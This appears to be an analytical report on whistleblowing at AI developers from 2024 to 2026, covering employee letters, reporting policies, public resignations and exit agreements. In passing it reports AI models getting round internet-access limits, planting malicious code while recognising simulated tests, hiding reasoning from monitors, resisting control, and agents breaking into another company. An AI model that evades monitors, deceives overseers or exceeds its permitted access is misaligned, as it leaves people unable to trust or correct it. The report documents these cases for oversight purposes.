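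Existing law helps some employees. One who can present a safety problem as a financial irregularity, for instance because the company misled investors about it, may be covered by financial whistleblower protections. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that public-health rules might also cover certain catastrophic risks, but that they fit less well with something like AI persuasion. To report a risk that doesn't fit these rules safely, an employee has to describe it as a different kind of problem.

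The gap has narrowed since the letter. For example, California had no AI safety law in 2024, so the complaint that OpenAI broke that law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex could not have been made then. A bill in Congress would go further and cover failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, but it had not passed by January 2026.

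Someone could accept all five premises and still reject part of what the signatories wanted. The premises show that staff need some protected way to report dangers that are legal, but they justify reporting to the public only if nobody else can act on the report. The signatories seem to have recognized this, because they made their case conditional on there being "no effective government oversight".

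### The four principles

The signatories asked developers to commit to four things:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
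3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public or with any of those bodies, so long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. If other processes have failed and a current or former employee then makes confidential information about risks public, the company will not punish that person for it.

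The contested promise concerns publishing confidential information, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns exists, people should try it first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

The letter's fourth principle does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed. An employee may report a weak safeguard and hear two months later that management has considered the matter and disagrees. The employee may then conclude that the process failed, while management will think it worked. The fourth principle also has no exception for trade secrets, although the third does.

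Legislators can make such a rule more precise, as European law shows. In the European appendix to its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) explains that EU law may protect a person who goes to the media or a civil society group in limited circumstances. The person may be protected if they first reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action by the legal deadline. Protection may also apply if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the person reasonably believes that telling the authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A deadline resolves much of the dispute over when a process has failed. However, the EU rules mainly concern breaches of EU law, so they don't cover some conduct that is dangerous but legal.

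### Too few facts, too many secrets

On the day the letter was published, Platformer complained that it contained few details. The signatories described no incident, named no model and gave no date for any unsafe act. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also wrote that people who sign such letters say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

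The signatories answer that their agreements stopped them from saying more. That may be true, but an outsider can't distinguish a signatory who is holding back a serious fact from one who has none. Three months later, Saunders made his allegation about OpenAI's security to the Senate, in testimony that reprinted the letter, so at least one signatory did have something specific to say. But former staff could evidently say a great deal about where the technology was heading. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the route to superintelligence on the same day as the letter, though Platformer found his hypotheses untestable for the time being.

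The letter is evidence about the conditions in which staff could speak, but it is hardly any evidence about particular safety practices and can't help establish whether OpenAI ran a certain test or fixed a certain fault. If interviews with OpenAI staff in mid-2024 had produced no complaints, the four anonymous signatories would be a reason not to conclude that staff had none. A reviewer could also ask the named signatories for their own accounts. Until they give them, the 13 signatures count as one statement, because no signatory set out separately what he or she had seen. The three endorsers supported the proposals but did not testify to any fact about OpenAI.

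Companies object instead that they need secrecy. OpenAI avoided the subject in its first reply. In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, a spokesperson gave the same general statement about safety and debate that Goldman received two months later, and OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee. The company was plainer in January 2026, when it introduced its revised policy. OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. It cited the technology's implications for American national security.

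This objection has considerable merit. An employee who knows that a safeguard is weak may not know how much the details would help an attacker, and can't take them back once they are public. But the objection applies mainly to publication. A report to a regulator or a qualified independent body need not make anything public, and the signatories had asked for both routes. A company that fears leaks also has a reason to make those routes work. Transformer's writer, a journalist who has dealt with many whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. Neither side has a good answer for the case of an employee whose report gets a fair hearing and is then rejected.

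Some whistleblower advocates would object that the signatories conceded too much by agreeing to try an approved process first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites figures from the SEC, the American financial regulator. About 75 per cent of successful cases in 2021 involved people who had first reported internally, as did 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations, so they don't establish the roughly sixfold difference in retaliation risk that combining them would suggest. Some of the difference is also unavoidable, since a company can't punish a report it doesn't know about. Even so, the National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the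 reports.

### What developers have done since

OpenAI launched its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter, so it was not a concession to the signatories. It let employees report anonymously to the company, which was only part of what the signatories later requested. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document that it replaced with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, and judged that it at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI has a reason to be encouraging, because it wants other companies to publish their policies too, but anyone can check its assessment against the policy.

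For reports inside the company, the policy largely covers conduct that is dangerous but legal. OpenAI invites staff to report any good-faith "AI Safety Concern", even if no law has been broken. Its examples include non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Staff may also go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company.

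OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report is about misconduct, which covers intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies, the policy provides for an investigation, with a target of acknowledging the report within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. AIWI praised these deadlines, but the policy sets none for safety concerns. For those, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless, but can't show that anyone deliberately broke a rule, gets this slower and weaker procedure. Many of the signatories' worries would probably have been classified as safety concerns.

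OpenAI has partly met the letter's request on anonymous reporting and has refused its request on publication. The policy has no route to an independent expert organisation. It mentions former employees only in the European appendix, although the signatories had asked for them to have the same access as current staff. It lists media leaks as a form of misconduct that colleagues should report. It also forbids retaliation and makes it punishable by dismissal, but AIWI points out that American employers can usually dismiss staff at will and that nothing in the policy makes the promise legally enforceable. There is a dispute over whether OpenAI kept that promise when it dismissed the safety researcher Korbak and his two colleagues.

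Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and AIWI says it did so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The policy is narrower than OpenAI's and covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the executive responsible for that framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor how the reporting system works and to have it reviewed internally and externally, a commitment AIWI had not seen from any other frontier developer. The company updated the policy in March 2026. By July, it listed three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. An employee worried that the framework itself is too weak would apparently have to raise the concern under their own name.

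Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full policy by January 2026. AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to do so, and its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he did not name, had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The companies' survey answers give some details of the unpublished policies. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, and not the other concerns on the institute's list, such as breaches of the company's own safety framework. This is very close to the gap the signatories had described, though xAI's framework lets staff report non-compliance anonymously.

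The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies in November 2025, with 10 as the highest mark.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
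| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies did fairly well at inviting reports but badly at every later step. None of the five companies scored any points for letting whistleblowers appeal or for checking for retaliation over the following year. OpenAI's revision has since improved its follow-up, as the company may now contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes if they reported retaliation or harassment.

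The scores warrant some caution. Google came first, but the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy, so its score must depend heavily on the company's own description. OpenAI received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, which is hard to reconcile with the policy it published two months later.

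A company's practice can also differ from its policy. By July 2026 Meta's mark for provisions specific to AI safety had risen from 0 to 8, yet the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta was undermining its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The institute's record of incidents is also hard to interpret, because a company may have no known whistleblowers if it treats staff well or if nobody there dares to speak. The record contains no whistleblowing or retaliation cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, all of which received failing grades for governance.

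Figures on how staff use the channels would help distinguish between those explanations. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous and how many staff face retaliation for reporting. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about use of its system, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had committed to regular publication when AIWI assessed their policies. A reviewer with access to the company can ask for the same numbers. If most reports are anonymous, staff probably trust the channel more than they trust their managers. If a company with thousands of employees receives hardly any reports, the reviewer should ask staff whether they know the channel exists.

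## The resignations of 2026

Developers had better reporting channels by early 2026 than when the right-to-warn letter appeared, but staff kept resigning publicly. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, Caitlin Kalinowski and David Robinson left OpenAI. Alex Turner, who later testified in New York, left Google DeepMind. Some described what they had seen at work, while others mostly said what they feared would happen.

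### February to June

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. On 9 February he posted a letter he had shared with colleagues, which warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He came closest to giving a reason when he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

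"Repeatedly seen" suggests that Sharma had particular occasions in mind, and few people were better placed to observe Anthropic's safeguards. But he might have meant a test that someone dropped to meet a launch date, or an ordinary argument about priorities. The remark is also too vague for Anthropic to rebut, so a reviewer would have to ask him which occasions he meant.

Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week with a guest essay in the New York Times about the company's move into advertising. The essay's title, quoted in 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, accused OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistakes. Her complaint was about the business model, which a safety framework that tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks would not cover. To assess it, a reviewer would need other records, such as any targets for how much time people spend with the chatbot and the rules on using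 their conversations to choose adverts.

Kalinowski, who led hardware work at OpenAI, left in March over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Turner left Google DeepMind in June over a similar deal, which he later said came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". A reviewer who could get the contracts could check what they restrict. Someone can object to a military customer without having seen any lapse in testing, so these two departures provide little evidence about how well either company evaluates its models. Turner's testimony about the oversight measures he proposed is relevant to governance, however.

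### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September in a long social media post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

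Most of this is judgement. Coxon can report what colleagues told him, but not how deeply thousands of people have internalized anything. His comparison is still worth following up, since few people have worked at both companies. A reviewer could give staff at both the same anonymous survey, asking, for instance, whether they expect a serious accident and whether they would delay a launch to prevent one.

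He predicted that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Former staff had made similar predictions, but this time two current Anthropic employees publicly supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

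Hubinger is a better source than Coxon on the missing plan because he works on the problem, he still has access to whatever plans exist, and the admission doesn't obviously benefit his employer. Marks also confirmed Coxon's explanation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But neither Hubinger nor Marks, according to Nolan's report of their posts, endorsed the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and both kept their jobs there. Someone could share Coxon's estimate of the danger and still think it better for Anthropic to keep competing than to stop.

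Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A survey comparing employees' concern across job grades could test that, though senior staff might answer with the company's reputation in mind.

As personal estimates spread, they can easily be mistaken for company positions. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* attributes the figure of more than 10 per cent to Anthropic, but Hubinger gave it as his own view. Such worries are not confined to people who resign. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots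 rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing a rebellion led by elite researchers inside their own companies.

### David Robinson's essay, claim by claim

On 3 October The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for three and a half years. The essay is short (1,270 words, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*), but it mixes several kinds of claim that a reviewer should treat differently.

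| Robinson's claim | Kind | What it adds for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| He worked on the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches | His own work | Shows what he can be asked about |
| He knew of no colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe | Observation | New, and staff records could test it |
| Staff were too busy with launches to consider major changes | Observation | New, and work plans could test it |
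| A monitor alerted staff but did not stop a model in training | Repeated from OpenAI | Nothing beyond OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic once disabled its own safeguards by mistake | Repeated from Anthropic | Nothing beyond Anthropic's admission |
| A good score on safety tests does not prove a model safe | Technical judgement | Little, since published evaluations say much the same |
| Releasing systems and fixing them afterwards guarantees periodic failures | Argument | Readers can assess it without inside knowledge |
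| OpenAI's culture is broken | Judgement | A lead, from someone well placed to judge |
| Failures will grow, and one may be irreversible | Forecast | No new evidence |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* says he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, while *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, says he led the drafting of the current version. Either way, he could probably explain what particular commitments meant. If he worked on the revision that Steven Adler criticized, he may know why OpenAI dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models.

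The 12 safety reports matter more, because OpenAI publishes one with each major model and outsiders rely on them for the results of its tests. In its long retelling of Robinson's essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 includes no case in which he calls a report false or says a launch broke the framework. If he stands by all 12, his criticism concerns how OpenAI works, not the accuracy of what it published. If he doubts any of them, a reviewer would have to re-examine those reports. For each launch, the reviewer could ask how long his team had between the last test results and publication, what colleagues cut from the draft, and whether a bad result caused a delay.

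Robinson's remark about missing expertise is probably the most useful new claim in the essay. He can speak only for the people he met in a company of thousands, but OpenAI could check the claim against its staff records in a day or two. Even if he is right, the company could have learned from aviation or nuclear power through consultants or published standards, so a reviewer should ask about those as well.

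The complaint about time explains why he left. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article that draws on Business Insider, reports that he considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but concluded that he and his colleagues were always busy with current projects and that pressure had to come from outside. A list of the safety proposals his team postponed, with dates and reasons, would be much better evidence of this workload problem than his recollection. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's former safety chief, would be an obvious second witness.

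Robinson's account of the monitor is alarming, but the incident was already public. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its security. It then disclosed that a model in training had got round limits on its internet access. Globes reports that the monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. A person stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to 华尔街见闻. A reviewer who cited both OpenAI's report and Robinson's essay for this would be counting one source twice. Robinson would add something only if he knew more than OpenAI published, such as whether anyone had tested the automatic shutdown beforehand.

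Robinson also doubted safety tests, arguing that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently once people are using it. 华尔街见闻 pairs this argument with a September evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model planted malicious code in 29.2 per cent of runs, but often wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Apollo, an outside evaluator, concluded that good behaviour in such tests could not show whether Astra was aligned. These results are better evidence than Robinson's opinion because other researchers can examine how the evaluators obtained them.

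His central argument is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. "Guarantees" is a little strong, since OpenAI also tests models before release and his own reports recorded the results. But any method that relies on finding faults in use will let some of them reach users.

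Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people can recover from the worst failure. People could usually recover from a faulty chatbot in 2022, but Robinson thinks this will stop being true, and cites Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its foundation in September. Christiano had warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. His warning is a forecast, though an awkward one for OpenAI because he is now a director there.

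The reactions reported in 华尔街见闻 concern the same question. Brundage thought the approach might have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer did. The pseudonymous commentator roon told him that iterative deployment had been a huge success. Both could be right, because a method can work well until the systems become too dangerous for it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, noted that aviation learned its safety lessons through heavy losses but had time to learn them, which AI does not. His point supports Robinson's sense of urgency, but also suggests that an older industry's methods may be hard to copy quickly.

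A reviewer could use incident logs to test Robinson's claim that failures are growing, but would have to account for the number of agents in use and for better detection. Either could raise the number of recorded failures without any decline in care.

The essay's examples don't establish that "broken" is the right conclusion. Joshua Achiam, who spent nearly nine years at OpenAI, called Robinson sober and non-ideological, and agreed that safety practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Achiam is another well-informed former insider, but his agreement is also an opinion. Robinson repeated the charge on NPR a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), but that doesn't make it better supported.

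OpenAI told reporters that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring and "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage". It said it paused training or held models back when necessary. Formosa Deportiva reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled a release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The pause came after things had gone wrong, which fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise. The cancelled release fits OpenAI's description better, because staff found the problem before the public had the model. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company that summer, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance that it can manage all its models.

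### What the New York hearing added

Two days after Robinson's essay appeared, the New York City Council held its hearing on AI. All 51 members were called to sit as a single committee, which the council had not done since 2022, according to Gioino. Coxon came voluntarily, while Turner and Kokotajlo had received subpoenas.

Turner's account of the 25 pages he sent to Demis Hassabis was the most specific testimony from the former employees, but Coxon was also more concrete than he had been online. Coxon said that in his last work at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it. He knows this first-hand, and it raises questions for a reviewer that his posts did not, such as which of his tasks the AI had taken over, who checked its output, and whether anyone at Anthropic had assessed the risk of handing that work to it.

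Kokotajlo gave a reason to distrust developers' own assurances. He said the field was "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train AI systems without really designing them. A company could therefore believe it had solved a safety problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Coxon and Robinson both blamed a start-up habit of moving fast and repairing the damage afterwards. These critics read one another, and Robinson wrote that he agreed with "other recently departed staff", so the three critics' views can't be treated as independent.

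Like OpenAI's Dwyer, the representatives of Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. That may have been honest, since there is no accepted way to measure it, but it was odd coming from Anthropic, whose alignment science lead had published a figure a month earlier. The council might have learned more by asking what test result or incident would make each company stop training a model, because it could later compare the answer with what the company did.

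### Unnamed insiders in November

Seven weeks after the hearing, Axios published a report based on unnamed sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, they said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that in some tests the models had been difficult or even impossible to control. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

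According to Inc. Russia, some of the sources expected technical solutions to keep new models under control, while others wanted to stop training more powerful ones. This disagreement makes it less likely that they were repeating an agreed message.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. In IBTimes UK's account of the replies, neither company denied that its models had misled monitors. Anthropic's reply supports part of the warning, since the company concedes that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it.

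Current employees can see things that former employees cannot. Robinson could describe OpenAI up to the start of October, but not a model trained in November. Current employees also risk more by speaking out, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the New York hearing. Many of them would probably talk to a reporter only if they could remain anonymous.

Anonymity makes sources' accounts much harder to use. When Robinson says he oversaw 12 safety reports, OpenAI can correct him if he is wrong, and a reviewer can ask him questions. Readers of the Axios report can't tell whether a source ran the test in question or heard about it secondhand. A reporter may know, but often has to leave out the details that would show it because they could identify the source. Unnamed people also risk less embarrassment if they are wrong.

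The number of sources can mislead too. The report cites "more than two dozen" in total, but perhaps only two or three of them saw a model deceive its monitors, and several may have described the same test. Inc. Russia describes them as people familiar with the developers' internal discussions, so some may not have been employees. Kahn's six anonymous sources made a narrower claim, about OpenAI's compute.

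The November report therefore gives a reviewer with access to the companies good reason to request particular records, including every test since the summer in which a model's explanation differed from its recorded reasoning, and every occasion on which staff lost control of a model, even briefly. Congress could also seek testimony. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees". If the employees testified, lawmakers could ask them what they had seen themselves, though by speaking openly they could lose the protection of anonymity.

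### Whether anyone can check the warnings

Formosa Deportiva notes that critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. This is largely right for the headline probabilities. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in October that there was about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. If everyone is alive in ten years, both his estimate and an estimate of 1 per cent could still have been reasonable.

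Averaging the published figures wouldn't give a more reliable estimate, because they refer to different events. Irving and Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction, but only Hubinger limited his figure to the next decade. Turner estimated the chance of an AI takeover, and Coxon estimated the chance of a loss of human control, which "could" end in extinction. An insider's estimate is mainly useful as a sign of how seriously someone close to the work takes the danger.

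But the objection does not apply to everything these people said. Some of their claims are factual, such as whether OpenAI employed anyone who had kept a nuclear reactor safe, or whether a monitor stopped a model. Others are hard to check only because developers keep the evidence private. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot assess the threats described in November because the characteristics of the unreleased models are secret. A developer that considers the warnings exaggerated could let a reviewer examine those models. The same standard applies to developers' assurances, since outsiders also cannot verify that OpenAI keeps its models within what it can "safely manage".

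Kokotajlo's argument is harder to assess. If developers can't detect misaligned models, a bad test result shows that a model is dangerous, but a good one may show only that the model has learned to pass. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that no evidence could count against his warning. A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by testing the developer's ability to detect faults. An outside team could train a model to have a hidden fault, mix that model with several normal ones and ask the developer's staff to find it. Repeated failure would support Kokotajlo's claim, but if the staff usually succeeded, the claim would look weaker, at least for the kinds of fault the outside team knew how to create.

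## What a former employee is free to say

Many of the public accounts from 2024 to 2026 lack the details a reviewer would need to check them. One possible reason is that the people who gave them had signed contracts limiting what they could say.

A confidentiality agreement protects non-public information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and the facts are already public. Suppose a former evaluator knows that managers cut a model's testing from four weeks to one. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can say that the company tests too little, but she can't name the model or give the number of weeks. If she has signed only a non-disparagement agreement, she can repeat a testing period the company has published, but she can't say it was too short.

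Confidentiality removes detail from a former employee's account, and readers usually notice the gaps. They can't notice the criticism that non-disparagement removes, because someone who is forbidden to criticise will probably publish nothing, or only the pleasant parts. Non-disparagement also skews the public record in the company's favour, since former staff who liked the company remain free to write about it.

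Former employees may stay silent about more than their contracts forbid them to discuss. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) notes that it is often unclear what breaches a non-disparagement clause and whether a court would enforce it. The National Labor Relations Board severely restricted such clauses in American severance agreements in 2023, but the ruling did not apply to supervisors. Someone who led a safety team might therefore have had less protection than the people they managed.

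### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that contained both kinds of clause. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox on 17 May. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that it forbade former staff from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

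The threat to vested equity was the unusual part. Employees tended to regard it as pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. *OpenAI fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) goes through the documents that Piper published. In one case, the company gave a departing employee seven days, although the original contract had allowed 60, and its lawyer discouraged the employee from consulting an attorney. OpenAI extended the deadline when people objected. Someone who drafts employment contracts for a living told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but that seven days was highly unusual and not acceptable.

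Mowshowitz writes that everyone signed the agreement until Daniel Kokotajlo refused in April 2024. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. He had no assurance when he refused that he would keep it. Piper's reporting followed, and the agreement became public largely because Kokotajlo had not accepted its secrecy clause.

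One reader of Mowshowitz's post was shocked that nobody had refused to sign earlier. Another replied that few people would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read. That seems right, so signing is poor evidence that someone was content with the company. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but would not have released him from any confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined.

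Altman responded on 18 May in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it.

Four days later Vox published a second report, based on what Gizmodo describes as hundreds of leaked documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the equity, and they included the power to take it back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Altman could have signed the papers without reading every clause, though Mowshowitz finds it implausible that OpenAI's executives did not know. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun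 updating its documents in April. Piper found the same kind of language in documents that Lightcap signed on 29 April.

When the practice ended matters more to a reviewer than whether Altman knew about it. Anyone who left OpenAI before late May 2024 probably signed the agreement, and a reviewer should keep that in mind when reading anything they published before then.

### What OpenAI released people from

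OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May to say that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo's units were therefore safe too. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

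The exception may matter more than it seems, because senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. Mowshowitz suggests Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, as a plausible example. That is a guess, but a reviewer could ask any senior former employee whether they agreed to such terms.

It is also somewhat unclear how many people OpenAI released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) put it at "a majority" of past employees. But according to an August letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI told a group of senators in July that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees. OpenAI may have dropped the exception for mutual clauses by then, or its statement may have been loosely worded. Warren's office asked in the letter for copies of what the company had sent to staff.

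Mowshowitz doubted that the release was legally binding, because the former employees had signed no new agreement and given nothing in return. He also thought it was unclear whether the person who wrote the message had the authority to make the promise. These worries are reasonable, though a company that had told former staff in writing that they could speak would probably struggle to sue one of them for it. A reviewer can address these worries by asking to see the message each person received.

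A person who is still bound by the old secrecy clause can't say so. Readers of Mowshowitz's post suggested adapting a method used by companies that fear secret government orders. Anyone not under a secret agreement publishes a dated statement saying so, and takes it down if it stops being true. Cullen O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI's governance team, has said publicly that he is under no non-disparagement obligation to the company. A reviewer can invite every witness to make a similar statement. Declining would suggest that a witness may still be bound, without requiring them to disclose it.

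According to press reports, the May release covered non-disparagement clauses and non-solicitation clauses (promises not to poach a company's staff or customers). It did not lift the duty of confidentiality. A former evaluator could now say that a test was inadequate but still couldn't show anyone the results.

### Control over share sales

OpenAI also had influence over former staff because it largely controlled whether they could sell their shares. The shares are not traded on a stock exchange, so holders mostly depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares at a set price. OpenAI had held only three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC reporting reproduced in Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions* (2024). Mowshowitz writes that when employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI threatened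 to exclude them from future tender offers instead. The effect would have been similar, because they could do little with equity they couldn't sell.

The existing rules already treated former staff worse than current staff. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), also from CNBC, reports that in at least two offers former staff could sell no more than $2 million of shares, compared with $10 million for current staff. Former staff usually had to wait months longer, and OpenAI excluded those who worked for competitors. The company also claimed the right to buy back units at "fair market value" at any time.

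OpenAI changed most of this in June 2024. It gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who had joined competitors sell, and promised not to force buy-backs. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. The new document did not settle whether former staff could join "donation rounds", in which employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

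Later sales suggest that OpenAI has kept to the broad outline. Fortune (2024) reported looser rules for that December's tender offer and said that Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic leaders might sell any OpenAI shares they owned. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. But a large purchase that included former employees' shares does not show that every critic could take part.

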